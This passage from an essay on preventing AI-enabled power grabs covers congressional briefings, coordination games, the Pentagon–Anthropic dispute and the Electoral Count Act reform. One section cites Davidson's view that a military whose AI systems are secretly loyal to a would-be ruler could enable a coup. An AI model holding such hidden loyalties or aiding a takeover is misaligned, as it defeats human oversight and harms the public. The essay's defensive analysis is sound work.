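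The eight cannot veto an operation. They can object to the president, and over several years they could press Congress not to refill the fund that pays for covert actions. Supporters of the procedure think it gives the eight real influence while protecting dangerous missions. Critics reply that members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the briefing with colleagues on their own committees. A legislator in that position would struggle to judge whether a new legal argument was sound, let alone draft a change to the law.

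In 2009, the House committee tried to let the intelligence committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit a briefing. The administration objected and said the president's advisers would recommend a veto. Congress settled for smaller changes in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting a briefing, and after 180 days he must either give every member of the two committees access to the information or explain to them why he will not. These limits are useful, but the president still makes the first decision, and 180 days could be a long time during an attempted power grab.

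Officials have also disagreed about which programmes count as covert actions. Secrecy News reported that Dennis Blair, as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither the NSA's Terrorist Surveillance Program nor the CIA's detention and interrogation programme was one. If he was right, neither should have had the restricted briefings meant for covert actions.

A complaint about a later director, Tulsi Gabbard, shows the conflict of interest more plainly. An anonymous insider accused her of withholding classified information for political reasons, and her own office had to refer the complaint to Congress. That took eight months, according to the Associated Press' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (2026), although the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, Mark Warner, said the law allows 21 days. The Gang of Eight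 then received a heavily redacted copy. Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and said the classified details required a long review, and an inspector general had found the main allegation not credible. The delay may have been innocent, but if the allegation had been true, the same procedure would have given the accused eight months' notice before Congress saw the complaint.

The executive branch could use the same powers over AI. It can classify a government project and influence who gets to use a private company's systems. An opinion article, The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, claims that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model even from the NSA, whose analysts had been using it to find weaknesses in classified networks. The article calls the underlying feud more political than technical. If that account is right,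 Davidson's proposal to give legislators and judges access to powerful AI would need legal protection against a president who wanted to take that access away.

Legislators may also have to ask the president for information about himself. In October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on how President Trump used AI chatbots in his official duties. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, press reports prompted the request, including one that described Trump spending hours with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company. Raskin and Garcia wanted to learn about records, contracts, security and past incidents, and the White House knew far more about all of these than they did.

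AI companies have comparable control over information about their own systems. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency", in which a company tells selected staff and government agencies about an internal system's capabilities and safeguards before using it. These private briefings could reveal much that outsiders now miss. But if the chief executive is the threat, his own subordinates may be writing the briefing, so someone outside his control would have to check it.

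### Briefing rivals at the same time

Nobody has to identify the attacker in advance if the people briefed can watch one another. An expert could warn both parties in Congress, an inspector general and several AI companies at once, so that no single recipient could bury the warning. If the expert briefs five people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that all five are hostile is about one in three million, so at least one defender will almost certainly hear the warning.

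But the chance that at least one of the five is hostile is about 23 per cent. The real chances may not be independent, since a president chooses his own officials and leads a party. Briefing more people makes the warning harder to suppress, but it also makes an attacker more likely to learn about the gap, which is another reason to keep the details of a gap out of broad briefings.

Rival parties can act as a check even when they must keep the details of a briefing secret, because they can contradict the president without revealing what officials told them. In March 2026, the administration briefed the Gang of Eight on US strikes against Iran, which President Trump had justified by citing imminent threats. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said he could not discuss a classified briefing. But Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran Say They’ve Still Not Seen* (2026)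 quotes Warner and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, publicly denying that they had seen evidence of an imminent threat.

However, they could do so only because officials had told them something. In September 2026, Mascaro and Finley (2026), in *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, reported that both Republicans and Democrats found a senior defence official frustratingly opaque. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Gabbard's office had twice temporarily stopped sending reports to Congress, after the operation against Iran in June 2025 and after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. 1news.az's *U.S. intelligence agencies have reduced the sharing of intelligence with Congress*, which relays the report, links the pauses to a feud between her office and the CIA. The cause may have been bureaucratic, but Congress went without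 reports twice when it had good reason to want them.

Members of rival parties may also read the same document differently. After seeing the complaint about Gabbard, the Republican chairmen of both intelligence committees rejected it as politically motivated, while Democrats kept asking about the delay. The Associated Press concluded that the complaint was unlikely to go further. The chairmen may have been right, given what the inspector general had found. But the opposition can't do much with a private warning if the majority controls the committees and the public hasn't seen the evidence.

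That control can change at an election. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Raskin and Garcia could only request a briefing in October, but Democratic-led committees will be able to demand documents. Briefing the opposition privately is therefore much more useful when it controls part of the legislature. It is less useful when a power grab could be over before the next election.

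Inspectors general can also be briefed and belong to neither party, but their decisions depend on who holds the office. Inspector General Christopher Fox sent Congress the complaint about Gabbard out of respect for his predecessor's decision, but wrote that he would not have considered it urgent himself. Courts are more independent, but they mostly cannot take private advice about a gap and must wait for a case.

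Rival AI companies have the technical knowledge to judge a warning and a commercial reason to expose one another. But their rivalry also gives each a reason to keep quiet if a government offers it the business that a less compliant competitor has lost. A warning can therefore reach every defender and still fail, because each has to guess what the others will do.

### Knowing separately and knowing together

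Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects limits on his power only while that serves his interests, which it does when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and expect one another to resist it. If they disagree, or if each group expects the others not to resist, he can violate the limits at little risk.

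His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a version in which the ruler takes 6 from a group but gains only 3, because half is destroyed. He can rob both groups, or rob one and give 1 of his 3 to the other. Resistance stops him only if both groups take part, and resisting costs a group something whether or not it works. If the game is played once, a selfish group that receives the bribe will not resist, so the victim has no reason to resist either.

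Weingast showed that the groups can escape this trap if they expect to keep meeting the ruler and care enough about the future. Each group defends the other as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever gives in, the cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on. Fear of that outcome makes even the bribed group resist, and since the ruler expects this, he never tries to rob either group. But a world in which he always robs one group and nobody resists is also stable, and which of the two occurs depends on what the groups expect of each other.

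Both groups also have to recognise the violation. This is easy in the game, where a player can watch his money disappear, but much harder when a leader removes checks one lawful step at a time. An agreed legal limit helps because people can react to the same event without first settling a philosophical dispute. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) develops a related idea in a model of legal order that relies entirely on decentralised enforcement, as in societies before the state.

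A simplified example with invented numbers shows why private warnings can fall short. An opposition party and a group of senior officers must each decide whether to resist a ruler, and each receives the following payoffs.

| | The other group resists | The other group acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **Resist** | 4 | −6 |
| **Acquiesce** | 0 | 0 |

If a group thinks the other will resist with probability *p*, it expects to gain

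4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

from resisting. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.6.

Suppose an expert warns both groups privately. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the expert has warned the other, and a 90 per cent chance that the other would resist if warned. An unwarned group would do nothing, so each group puts *p* at 0.45. Both therefore acquiesce, even though they know about the danger and would gain by resisting together.

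The expert can't solve this by telling the officers that the party also knows. The party still puts the chance that the officers will resist at 45 per cent, so it won't act, and officers who understand this won't either. If the expert then tells the party that the officers know, the officers may doubt that the party has been told, and the same problem recurs. A meeting with both groups present removes all these doubts. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies in this way. A ceremony passes on information and lets everyone in the audience see that everyone else has received it.

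Common knowledge makes joint resistance possible in the example, but not certain. Both groups resist if each is sure the other will, but both acquiesce if each expects the other to give in. They also acquiesce if each starts out thinking the other has a 0.5 probability of resisting, because that is below the threshold. They then need something to raise their confidence, such as a promise or a precedent. Coordination is harder for larger coalitions. If success required five other groups to join in, and each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so independently, the chance that all five would join is 59 per cent.

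Legal reform can lower the threshold for resisting. Suppose a statute protects officers who refuse unlawful orders and officials who report them, and reduces the loss from resisting alone from 6 to 2. A group then needs only a one in three chance that the other will resist. That chance is 45 per cent for the two groups that heard separate private warnings, so both would now act. Good protection for people who resist alone can therefore partly substitute for publicity, but only if they know about the protection and trust the courts to uphold it.

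Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* describes military coups as contests over expectations of this kind. Davidson told AXRP that Singh thinks soldiers dread fighting their own side and mostly want to end up with the winner. They therefore act on what they think other soldiers will do, and a coup succeeds once enough of them believe it already has. Davidson said a third of an army could not defeat the other two thirds if those two thirds had strong common knowledge that they were all loyal. But a much smaller minority could win if the loyal majority stayed silent and each unit took the others' silence for consent.

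By Davidson's account, the US armed forces are currently in the safer position. Their members strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. This shared expectation protects the country even if no one in the military has read about AI-enabled coups, but it would not automatically carry over to machines. Davidson told AXRP that if a tenth of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal, that might be enough for a coup, provided the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Lawmakers who want automated forces to resist would have to decide beforehand what those systems should do when the chain of command is in dispute.

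Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) tested a game based on Weingast's, with players as a leader and two potential victims. When the potential victims could send each other non-binding messages, leaders left both alone 25 to 37 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent. But some leaders could read the messages, and they used them to choose whom to attack. Public declarations of resistance may carry the same risk, because the first officials to speak out identify themselves.

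The 2012 experiments showed how effective that kind of targeting can be. In nine of the eight-round games, the leader began by robbing one player and bribing another, and only the bribed player resisted. In eight of those nine games, the leader then targeted that player. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that the leader could no longer tell who had resisted, bribed players became significantly more likely to resist. Messages that the leader could not see also helped a great deal, but with repeated play alone, leaders still divided their victims at least half the time. In a later version, Cason and Mui found the same rates of resistance when groups made the decisions instead of individuals.

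The participants were mostly student volunteers playing for modest sums, and a colonel risks much more. Still, the results are awkward for both sides of the argument. They suggest that defenders should talk to each other rather than be briefed separately, but also that the leader should not be able to overhear them. A closed meeting of all the defenders would suit them best, but somebody would have to keep the attacker out, and with power grabs nobody reliably knows who the attacker is. Publicity gives up the advantage of secrecy, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whom to admit.

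### The Pentagon and the AI companies

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI used an open letter to try to create common knowledge between rival AI companies. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic's competitors. The employees accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter's stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

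OpenAI's chief executive then said that his company had the same red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter eventually gathered nearly 900 signatures and that employees of rival companies later supported Anthropic in court. By then, everyone involved could see that many others objected.

It did not produce a joint refusal. After the government banned Anthropic's technology, rival companies pursued or expanded defence deals, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Weingast's model plausibly explains this, since a competitor that signs a contract is like the group that takes the bribe. Signing a letter also requires much less sacrifice than turning down a contract, and most of the signatories had no power to turn one down. The comparison has limits,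 because the Pentagon was a lawful customer negotiating terms and nobody was seizing the state. But it suggests that companies may know their rivals' positions exactly and still fail to act together.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who could win

Davidson and colleagues want powerful people to agree on limits before anyone knows who could seize power. To see why the timing matters, suppose that without limits one of ten leaders will take over, and each is equally likely to do so. A leader who would gain *W* by taking over and lose *L* if someone else did should accept limits unless *W* is more than nine times *L*. Most people would lose a great deal under someone else's dictatorship, so nearly all ten should agree.

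If one of them later reaches a 60 per cent chance of winning, he should accept limits only if *W* is less than two thirds of *L*. His interest in the agreement shrinks as his lead grows. The starting point is already less equal than in the example, because a sitting president and the heads of a few AI companies are far better placed than anybody else. Stix and colleagues expect companies that automate their own research to pull further ahead. If they are right, the leading contenders may soon become unwilling to accept limits.

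An early agreement also has to be common knowledge to be of much use. If ten leaders each told a trusted adviser that they opposed power grabs, none of them would have any more reason to expect help from the other nine. They need to hear each other commit to a rule clear enough that all of them would recognise a violation. If the rule were "No one may misuse military AI", they would argue about what counted as misuse just when they needed to act. A rule that large military AI systems must reject any order not approved by two named officials would be much easier to apply, because people could check whether both had approved.

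Wider awareness could strengthen the agreement by changing what a would-be ruler's allies expect to gain. In the past, a ruler who wanted followers had to keep at least some of his promises to them. Davidson and colleagues note that after an AI-enabled coup, he could replace even his closest supporters with loyal machines. The bribe in Weingast's game might then be worth nothing, because the ruler would no longer need the people who took it. A minister or general who understood this would have a selfish reason to refuse to help while the ruler still needed him, and a stronger one if he thought his colleagues understood it too.

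Common knowledge can also contribute to the scramble for power that Hadshar fears. When everybody hears that a small group could use AI to take over a country, each leader learns that his rivals have heard it too. Even a leader who trusts a rival's intentions may worry that the rival does not trust him and will move first.

Publicity can strengthen that suspicion by turning a private dispute into a public quarrel. Axios reported that the Pentagon official in charge of negotiations with Anthropic called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar with a "God complex" during the talks. Officials could present themselves as a check on an unelected executive who was trying to dictate to the armed forces, and Anthropic's supporters could present the company as a check on a government that wanted dangerous powers. An onlooker urged to stop power grabs would not have known from that appeal which side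 to oppose.

Still, publicity probably adds less to leaders' fears than to everyone else's awareness. The few people who could win a scramble already watch one another and employ advisers to think about their rivals. The officers and civil servants who would have to refuse an order are much more numerous, and many of them may never have considered whether they would. If publicity convinces them that others would refuse too, it also weakens the case for moving first. That advantage disappears if AI has already replaced the people who would have refused, or if one leader has a lead that he expects to lose, in which case a public warning could do more to hurry him than to stop him.

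A would-be usurper can also sign the same public pledge as everyone else without giving anything up, hoping that it makes them relax. Each leader would therefore want some way to see what the others' AI projects are doing. Inspections that report to several rivals at once would give them that. If the reports went only to the head of state, the others would have to rely on his word.

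## Whether published weaknesses are repaired before they are used

Unlike the leak about Section 215, a published warning may concern a gap that nobody has used yet. The Electoral Count Act of 1887, which governs how the US Congress counts the votes for president, is the best test of such warnings. Scholars criticised its wording in print for more than a century, but Congress did not change it. After the 2020 election, lawyers for the defeated president tried to exploit it, and Congress rewrote it within two years. Investigators later published some of the lawyers' emails, so anyone can check whether the lawyers had read the warnings.

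### A law that hardly anyone could follow

Each state appoints electors, who vote for president in December and send certificates of their votes to Washington. On 6 January the two houses of Congress meet to count the votes, with the vice president presiding. The New Republic explains that under the Twelfth Amendment the vice president opens the certificates "and the votes shall then be counted". The amendment does not specify who counts them, or what happens if two groups both claim to be a state's electors. Several states sent rival certificates after the 1876 election, and Congress had to appoint a special commission to choose between them.

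Congress passed the 1887 act to settle such disputes, but the following year a political scientist called its main provision "almost unintelligible." Roll Call's *Old law could leave 2020 presidential race in stalemate* (2020) recalled that verdict five months before the election. It described two conflicting readings of what Congress should do if a state submitted two results and the House and Senate disagreed about which to accept. Under one reading, Congress should count the votes that the state's governor had backed, and under the other it should count none of the state's votes, a difference that could decide who became president in a close election.

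Scholars had returned to the act after the disputed election of 2000. Kesavan (2002), in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?*, argued that its main provision violated the Constitution and listed rival sets of electors among the problems worth considering before the next election. Edward Foley, a law professor at Ohio State University, gave a more specific warning in August 2019. In *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election* (Foley, 2019), he described how a dispute could grow out of the ordinary counting of late ballots. He called the existing rules "ambiguous and vulnerable to partisan posturing" and urged the country to confront the problem at once. In the version he published in a law journal in 2020, he asked Congress to amend the provision.

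Others soon joined him. In April 2020, a group of election scholars called the act "a morass of ambiguity", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *The Constitution and Contested Presidential Elections*. Just Security's *Navigating a Contested Election* (2020) examined claims that politicians might make in four swing states and explained how others could respond. By late 2020, anyone who followed election law knew about the weakness, but most voters had probably never heard of the act, and Congress had not amended it.

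### What the lawyers had read

After President Trump lost the 2020 election, two lawyers developed a plan to use Congress's count of electoral votes to keep him in office. Kenneth Chesebro, a volunteer adviser to the campaign, proposed that groups of Trump supporters in states he had lost should meet and cast electoral votes. John Eastman, a law professor at Chapman University, argued that Vice President Mike Pence could then treat those states as disputed. No state authority had certified these votes, so there was no real dispute.

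Eastman and Chesebro both cited published scholarship. In the memo reproduced as Democracy Docket's *January 6 scenario* (2023), Eastman claimed that one step in his argument agreed with Laurence Tribe, a liberal constitutional scholar at Harvard, and linked to an essay Tribe had written with two colleagues three months earlier. One of them, Michael Dorf, granted in *How An Essay by Neil Buchanan, Laurence Tribe, and Me Figured in Trump's Effort to Destroy the Republic* (2021) that the essay contained the arithmetical point Eastman took from it, about how to calculate a majority when some electors are missing. But the point was relevant only if one imagined that seven states had contested results and that Congress could ignore the 1887 act, and the essay had already condemned the idea that Congress could do so. In *John Eastman's "I'm Just a Mainstream Constitutional Lawyer" Defense* (2023),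 Dorf accused Eastman of distorting scholars' views to make his own look ordinary. Chesebro cited Tribe too, and Above the Law's *New Trump Coup Memo Just Dropped* (2023) quotes Tribe's reply that he had never embraced the proposition in question.

On 5 January 2021, the day before the count, Eastman emailed Kesavan's article to Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, with a note that there were credible arguments on both sides. Kesavan says that the act is unconstitutional, but he concludes from this that Congress must count every electoral vote, even one that breaks the Constitution's rules. That is close to the opposite of what Eastman wanted Pence to do.

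The lawyers used these works mostly to make a radical plan look more mainstream by attaching a liberal professor's name to it. The memos were private, so the professors could not see how their work had been used, or object, until the count was over.

Foley's article comes closer to what opponents of publicity fear. In the autumn of 2020, Eastman was helping Bruce Colbert, who ran a property owners' association in California, with a letter advising Trump on how to win a disputed count. *How are you feeling?* (Eastman and Colbert, 2020), an email exchange released by congressional investigators, discusses Foley's article repeatedly. Colbert wrote that the unresolved issues Foley had raised gave him the idea of asking the Supreme Court for certain orders. He also quoted Rosa Brooks, who co-founded a group that had run simulations of a contested election. She had advised leaders to find out in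 advance exactly what their powers were, and Colbert took this as a reason to prepare Trump's team. On 3 December, Eastman wrote that he had finished Foley's article and called it "interesting".

So at least two of the people Foley might have worried about did read his warning, and one of them used it as a source of ideas. Colbert seems to have thought of his letter as a defence, since he told Eastman that the Democrats planned to win the count through disruption and that Trump had to be ready for them. When an article explains how either party might exploit a law, each can take it as a description of the other's plans, and Hadshar's scramble for power could begin that way.

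### Whether they needed it

It is much less clear that the lawyers depended on Foley. Eastman had taken part in the legal arguments over the 2000 election and held a different view of the count then. The Volokh Conspiracy (2021) reports that the election scholar Derek Muller pointed out the contradiction and noted that the vice president presiding in 2000 would have been Al Gore, the Democratic candidate. Eastman had therefore known this part of the law for twenty years. The sentence in the Twelfth Amendment is also short enough that a lawyer with a motive would not need help to notice what it leaves out.

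The timing of his change of mind fits more than one explanation. The House January 6th Committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation* (2022) includes comments that Eastman made on a draft letter to Trump in October 2020. The draft proposed that the vice president could decide which electoral votes to count, and Eastman wrote that nothing in the text suggested this. By 3 December, in the same email in which he mentioned finishing Foley's article, he was discussing how best to establish that the vice president did have this power. Foley's account of the ambiguities may have helped him. But between those dates Trump lost the election and Eastman joined his legal team, which seems a better explanation for the change.

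Jacob told the committee that he argued with Eastman for up to two hours the day before the count. He asked whether Gore could have used the power Eastman claimed for Pence in 2000, or whether Vice President Kamala Harris could use it in 2024. Eastman said that neither should, but that Pence should use it now. Eastman also conceded that the Supreme Court would reject his theory 9-0, though he expected the courts to stay out of the matter.

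Part of the plan had no source in the literature. Eastman has since emphasised that he wanted Pence to halt the count and ask the states to review their results, rather than decide the outcome himself, though Jacob testified that on 5 January Eastman asked for electoral votes to be rejected outright. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, neither the law nor any earlier legal scholarship offered a basis for halting the count. Eastman could still have invented that argument if scholars had kept quiet about the 1887 act.

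One email suggests that publicity could endanger the plan as well as help it. Two weeks before the count, the advisers considered having Senate allies hold hearings on whether the 1887 act was constitutional. Eastman and Chesebro decided against it in *Draft 2, with edits* (2020), because hearings "could invite counter views". Eastman thought it better for Pence to act boldly and let others challenge him afterwards. People who hope to exploit a legal ambiguity may prefer that nobody discuss it beforehand.

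### How the defenders used the same material

Pence asked Jacob in early December how the count worked, because he had read claims that he had a significant role in it. Jacob told the committee that Pence's first instinct was that the framers would never have let one person, especially a candidate, decide an election. Jacob then read everything he could find on the amendment and the act, and examined every electoral count in the country's history. No vice president had ever claimed the power to reject votes. Jacob thought the wording of the amendment was somewhat ambiguous, while J. Michael Luttig, a retired conservative judge who also advised Pence, thought it perfectly clear, but they agreed about what Pence could do.

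With this research, Jacob could contest Eastman's historical claims one by one. Eastman cited Thomas Jefferson, who had presided over the count of his own election in 1801, but stopped relying on the example after Jacob showed that it did not support his argument.

Eastman could also have learned from Foley's article why his plan might fail. Foley later pointed out on the Election Law Blog that the shorter version of Eastman's memo did not discuss the Twentieth Amendment, which the article had covered. That amendment ends the president's term at noon on 20 January, whether or not Congress has finished counting. A standoff would therefore have strengthened the claim of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, to act as president. The article did not discourage Eastman, but a published analysis of a weakness can discourage an attacker if it also explains what the defenders could do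 next.

Pence was the most important of many people who refused. *Fake Electors and the "The President of the Senate Strategy"*, a chapter of the committee's final report, records that senior campaign lawyers withdrew from the plan and that officials running the Justice Department blocked a letter supporting it. No state legislature replaced its electors. Most of these people were lawyers or officials, and few could have needed legal scholarship to know that the loser of an election should not stay in office.

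The public also heard about the supposed weakness, but mostly from the people trying to exploit it. On 5 January, Trump told his followers on Twitter that the vice president could reject electors. Some of the crowd that stormed the Capitol the next day chanted that Pence should hang, partly because they wrongly believed he had this power and was refusing to use it. Two weeks of clear coverage of the vice president's powers might have made Trump's claim harder to believe. But a would-be usurper with a large audience can also tell voters about a legal gap, and will describe it unfairly, which complicates the case for public awareness.

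### The reform of 2022

Congress finally replaced the main provisions of the act in December 2022. Its lead sponsor was Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, and Ballotpedia's *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act of 2022* lists supporters ranging from Chris Murphy, a liberal Democrat, to Lindsey Graham, a Republican ally of Trump. *One Pager on Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022*, from Senator Collins's office, and *Reforming the Electoral Count Act*, from the League of Women Voters, give the main changes as follows.

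| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| **The vice president's role** | Not clearly defined | Solely ministerial, with no power to settle disputes |
| **Support needed for an objection** | One senator and one representative | One fifth of each house |
| **Disputes over a state's electors** | Conflicting readings of what Congress should do | Congress defers to the votes certified by the state's executive, subject to court rulings, and candidates get faster court review |
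| **A majority when some electors are missing** | Open to argument | Defined in the statute |

Under the new threshold, an objection needs the support of 20 senators and 87 representatives if no seats are vacant. Protect Democracy's *Electoral Count Act* explains that states must also appoint their electors on election day, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a major natural disaster. This stops a legislature from waiting for the result and then appointing different electors.

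The reform left at least one ambiguity. Members of Congress may still object that an elector's vote was not "regularly given", and Kesavan complained in 2002 that this phrase was far from clear.

A small group of senators negotiated the bill largely in private, but they could draw on published diagnoses and drafts. Muller told the Senate Rules Committee that the bill's seven aims were "hardly random". Senators had published a discussion draft with the same aims in February 2022, and the staff of a House committee had published a report that shared them. The House passed a rival bill that September by 229 votes to 203. The senators' version became law as part of a large spending bill, which the Senate passed on 22 December and the House on 23 December, according to Democracy Docket's *Electoral Count Reform Act Heads to President Biden for His Signature* (2022). President Biden signed it on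 29 December.

Advocates of openness can fairly say that two decades of published criticism allowed Congress to move quickly once it wanted to, because members did not have to work out the act's flaws during a crisis. Scholars who had studied the act could also explain the errors in Eastman's memo within days of reading it.

But publication had not produced a repair in all the years before the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that publishing a weakness is enough to get it fixed. The attack greatly raised the repair rate, which publication alone had hardly changed. Opponents of publicity can add that Foley's article reached Trump's lawyers well before it influenced Congress. It is harder for them to show that private warnings would have worked better, because legislators could already read the act for themselves and had little reason to spend time on it.

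Foley's warning may also have come too late to prevent the attempt. He posted his article 16 months before the count of January 2021. Even after the attack, with heavy press coverage and several drafts in circulation, Congress took nearly two years to pass a repair. At that speed, a repair begun on the day Foley published would have become law in the summer of 2021. Kesavan's article appeared more than 18 years before the count. For dangers that depend on future technology, a similarly early start would mean beginning repairs while the technology is still well short of what an attacker would need.

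### Why reform waits for a shock

Political scientists have studied this pattern in other areas of policy. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and without any particular crisis in mind. Elections and changes in the national mood make politicians more or less willing to act. Major reform becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Windows are usually short, so someone has to have a proposal ready and push for it.

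The Electoral Count Act fits this account well. The specialists had made their proposals by 2020. The attack of 6 January turned an obscure statute into a recognised problem and made some Republicans willing to restrict what a president's allies could do. The window had almost closed by the time the bill passed, because Republicans had won the House in November 2022 and were about to take control.

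Thomas Birkland calls an event such as the attack a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines this as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that earthquakes in the United States led to sustained attention in Congress because a community of engineers and earth scientists used each one to press for proposals they had already developed. Hurricanes did comparable damage, but no such community pressed for proposals after them, so Congress concentrated on relief. This gives scholars a reason to publish even when no policymakers are paying attention.

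In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs explained why the attention does not last by dividing public interest in a problem into five stages. At first only experts know about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines, then stays low with occasional revivals. But Downs noticed that laws and agencies created during the enthusiastic stage often survive it, and that the problem then gets more attention than it did before. Reformers who don't act during the enthusiastic stage may have to wait until public interest rises again.

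The theory is discouraging if the disaster itself opens the window for reform. A legislature that failed to prevent an oil spill can pass a better law afterward, but one that failed to prevent a successful power grab may have no power to pass anything. The 2021 attempt could open a window only because it failed. For a focusing event to bring about laws against AI-enabled power grabs, it must frighten people without destroying the institutions that would respond. It could be a failed attempt, an attempt in another country, or a less serious abuse of the same weakness.

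### A film and the first computer crime laws

Fiction can also raise the alarm. In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military system by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later, he described the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

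A House subcommittee showed part of the film at a hearing in 1983, and a House committee report on computer crime the following year described the film's portrayal of automatic dialling and access as realistic. In October 1984, Congress passed the first federal law aimed specifically at computer crime, and in 1986 expanded it into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Experts had been giving the same warning for years. The engineer Willis Ware had written about the vulnerability of shared military computers in 1967, and according to Kaplan, the screenwriters asked him whether their plot was plausible. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, but Congress did not pass it. The film added almost nothing to what specialists knew, but it made the danger easy to picture and prompted the president to ask a question that his officials could have answered at any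 time.

*WarGames* may get too much credit. The same summer, the press reported that the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee, had broken into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them testified at the hearing where the subcommittee showed the film. Home computers were also spreading quickly, so Congress would probably have passed some law before long. The publicity also had a drawback, since the film showed a generation of teenagers that hacking was possible and exciting.

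Speed and alarm also shaped the laws. Directive 145 gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian government systems, but Congress took much of that role away in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The criminal law, which lasted longer, punished people who used a computer "without authorization" and, from 1986, those who exceeded the access they had. For decades courts disagreed about what this covered, and prosecutors sometimes treated a breach of an employer's rules or a website's terms as a federal crime. Critics attacked the law especially strongly after the 2013 suicide of the activist Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors had charged under it for downloading academic articles in bulk. The Supreme Court did not narrow the law until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

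A vivid story can therefore help pass a badly drafted law. In the case of power grabs, officials could use a broad rule against misusing government AI to target their opponents. The reform of the Electoral Count Act, which specialists had debated in detail, was narrower and more precise.

### The National Emergencies Act

Drafts and a shock are not always enough to produce reform, since Congress has had both for the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and has not repaired it. The act lets a president declare a national emergency and so gain access to more than a hundred special powers in other statutes. Congress meant it to restrain presidents, and it originally let majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not override the executive in this way. Two years later, Congress used a State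 Department funding bill to amend the act, which now requires a resolution that the president can veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of either house.

The weakness is well known. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, published a catalogue of emergency powers in December 2018, and its researcher Elizabeth Goitein wrote about them at length in The Atlantic. In February 2019, after Congress refused to fully fund his wall on the Mexican border, Trump declared an emergency and used it to redirect military construction funds. The timing is weak evidence that publicity gave him the idea, because earlier presidents had declared dozens of emergencies under the National Emergencies Act and White House lawyers could easily have found the weakness themselves.

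Both houses voted to end the border emergency, with some Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds required. Congress voted again later that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed that resolution too.

Reformers had a remedy in the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, introduced in 2019. Under the bill, an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. A president could still act at once in a real crisis, but would then need a majority in Congress, not just enough votes to sustain a veto. A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2021, the House passed a similar provision in the Protecting Our Democracy Act, but the Senate did not take it up. In 2024, committees in both houses backed versions of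 the proposal, again without a final vote.

Trump then used emergency declarations far more ambitiously in his second term, including to impose tariffs on most of the world. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the emergency statute he had relied on did not authorise tariffs. Importers could bring that case because they had paid the tariffs, which was an obvious injury that most people who object to an emergency cannot show. The ruling ended one use of emergency powers but did not change the procedure for ending an emergency, which Congress had still not repaired at the start of 2026.

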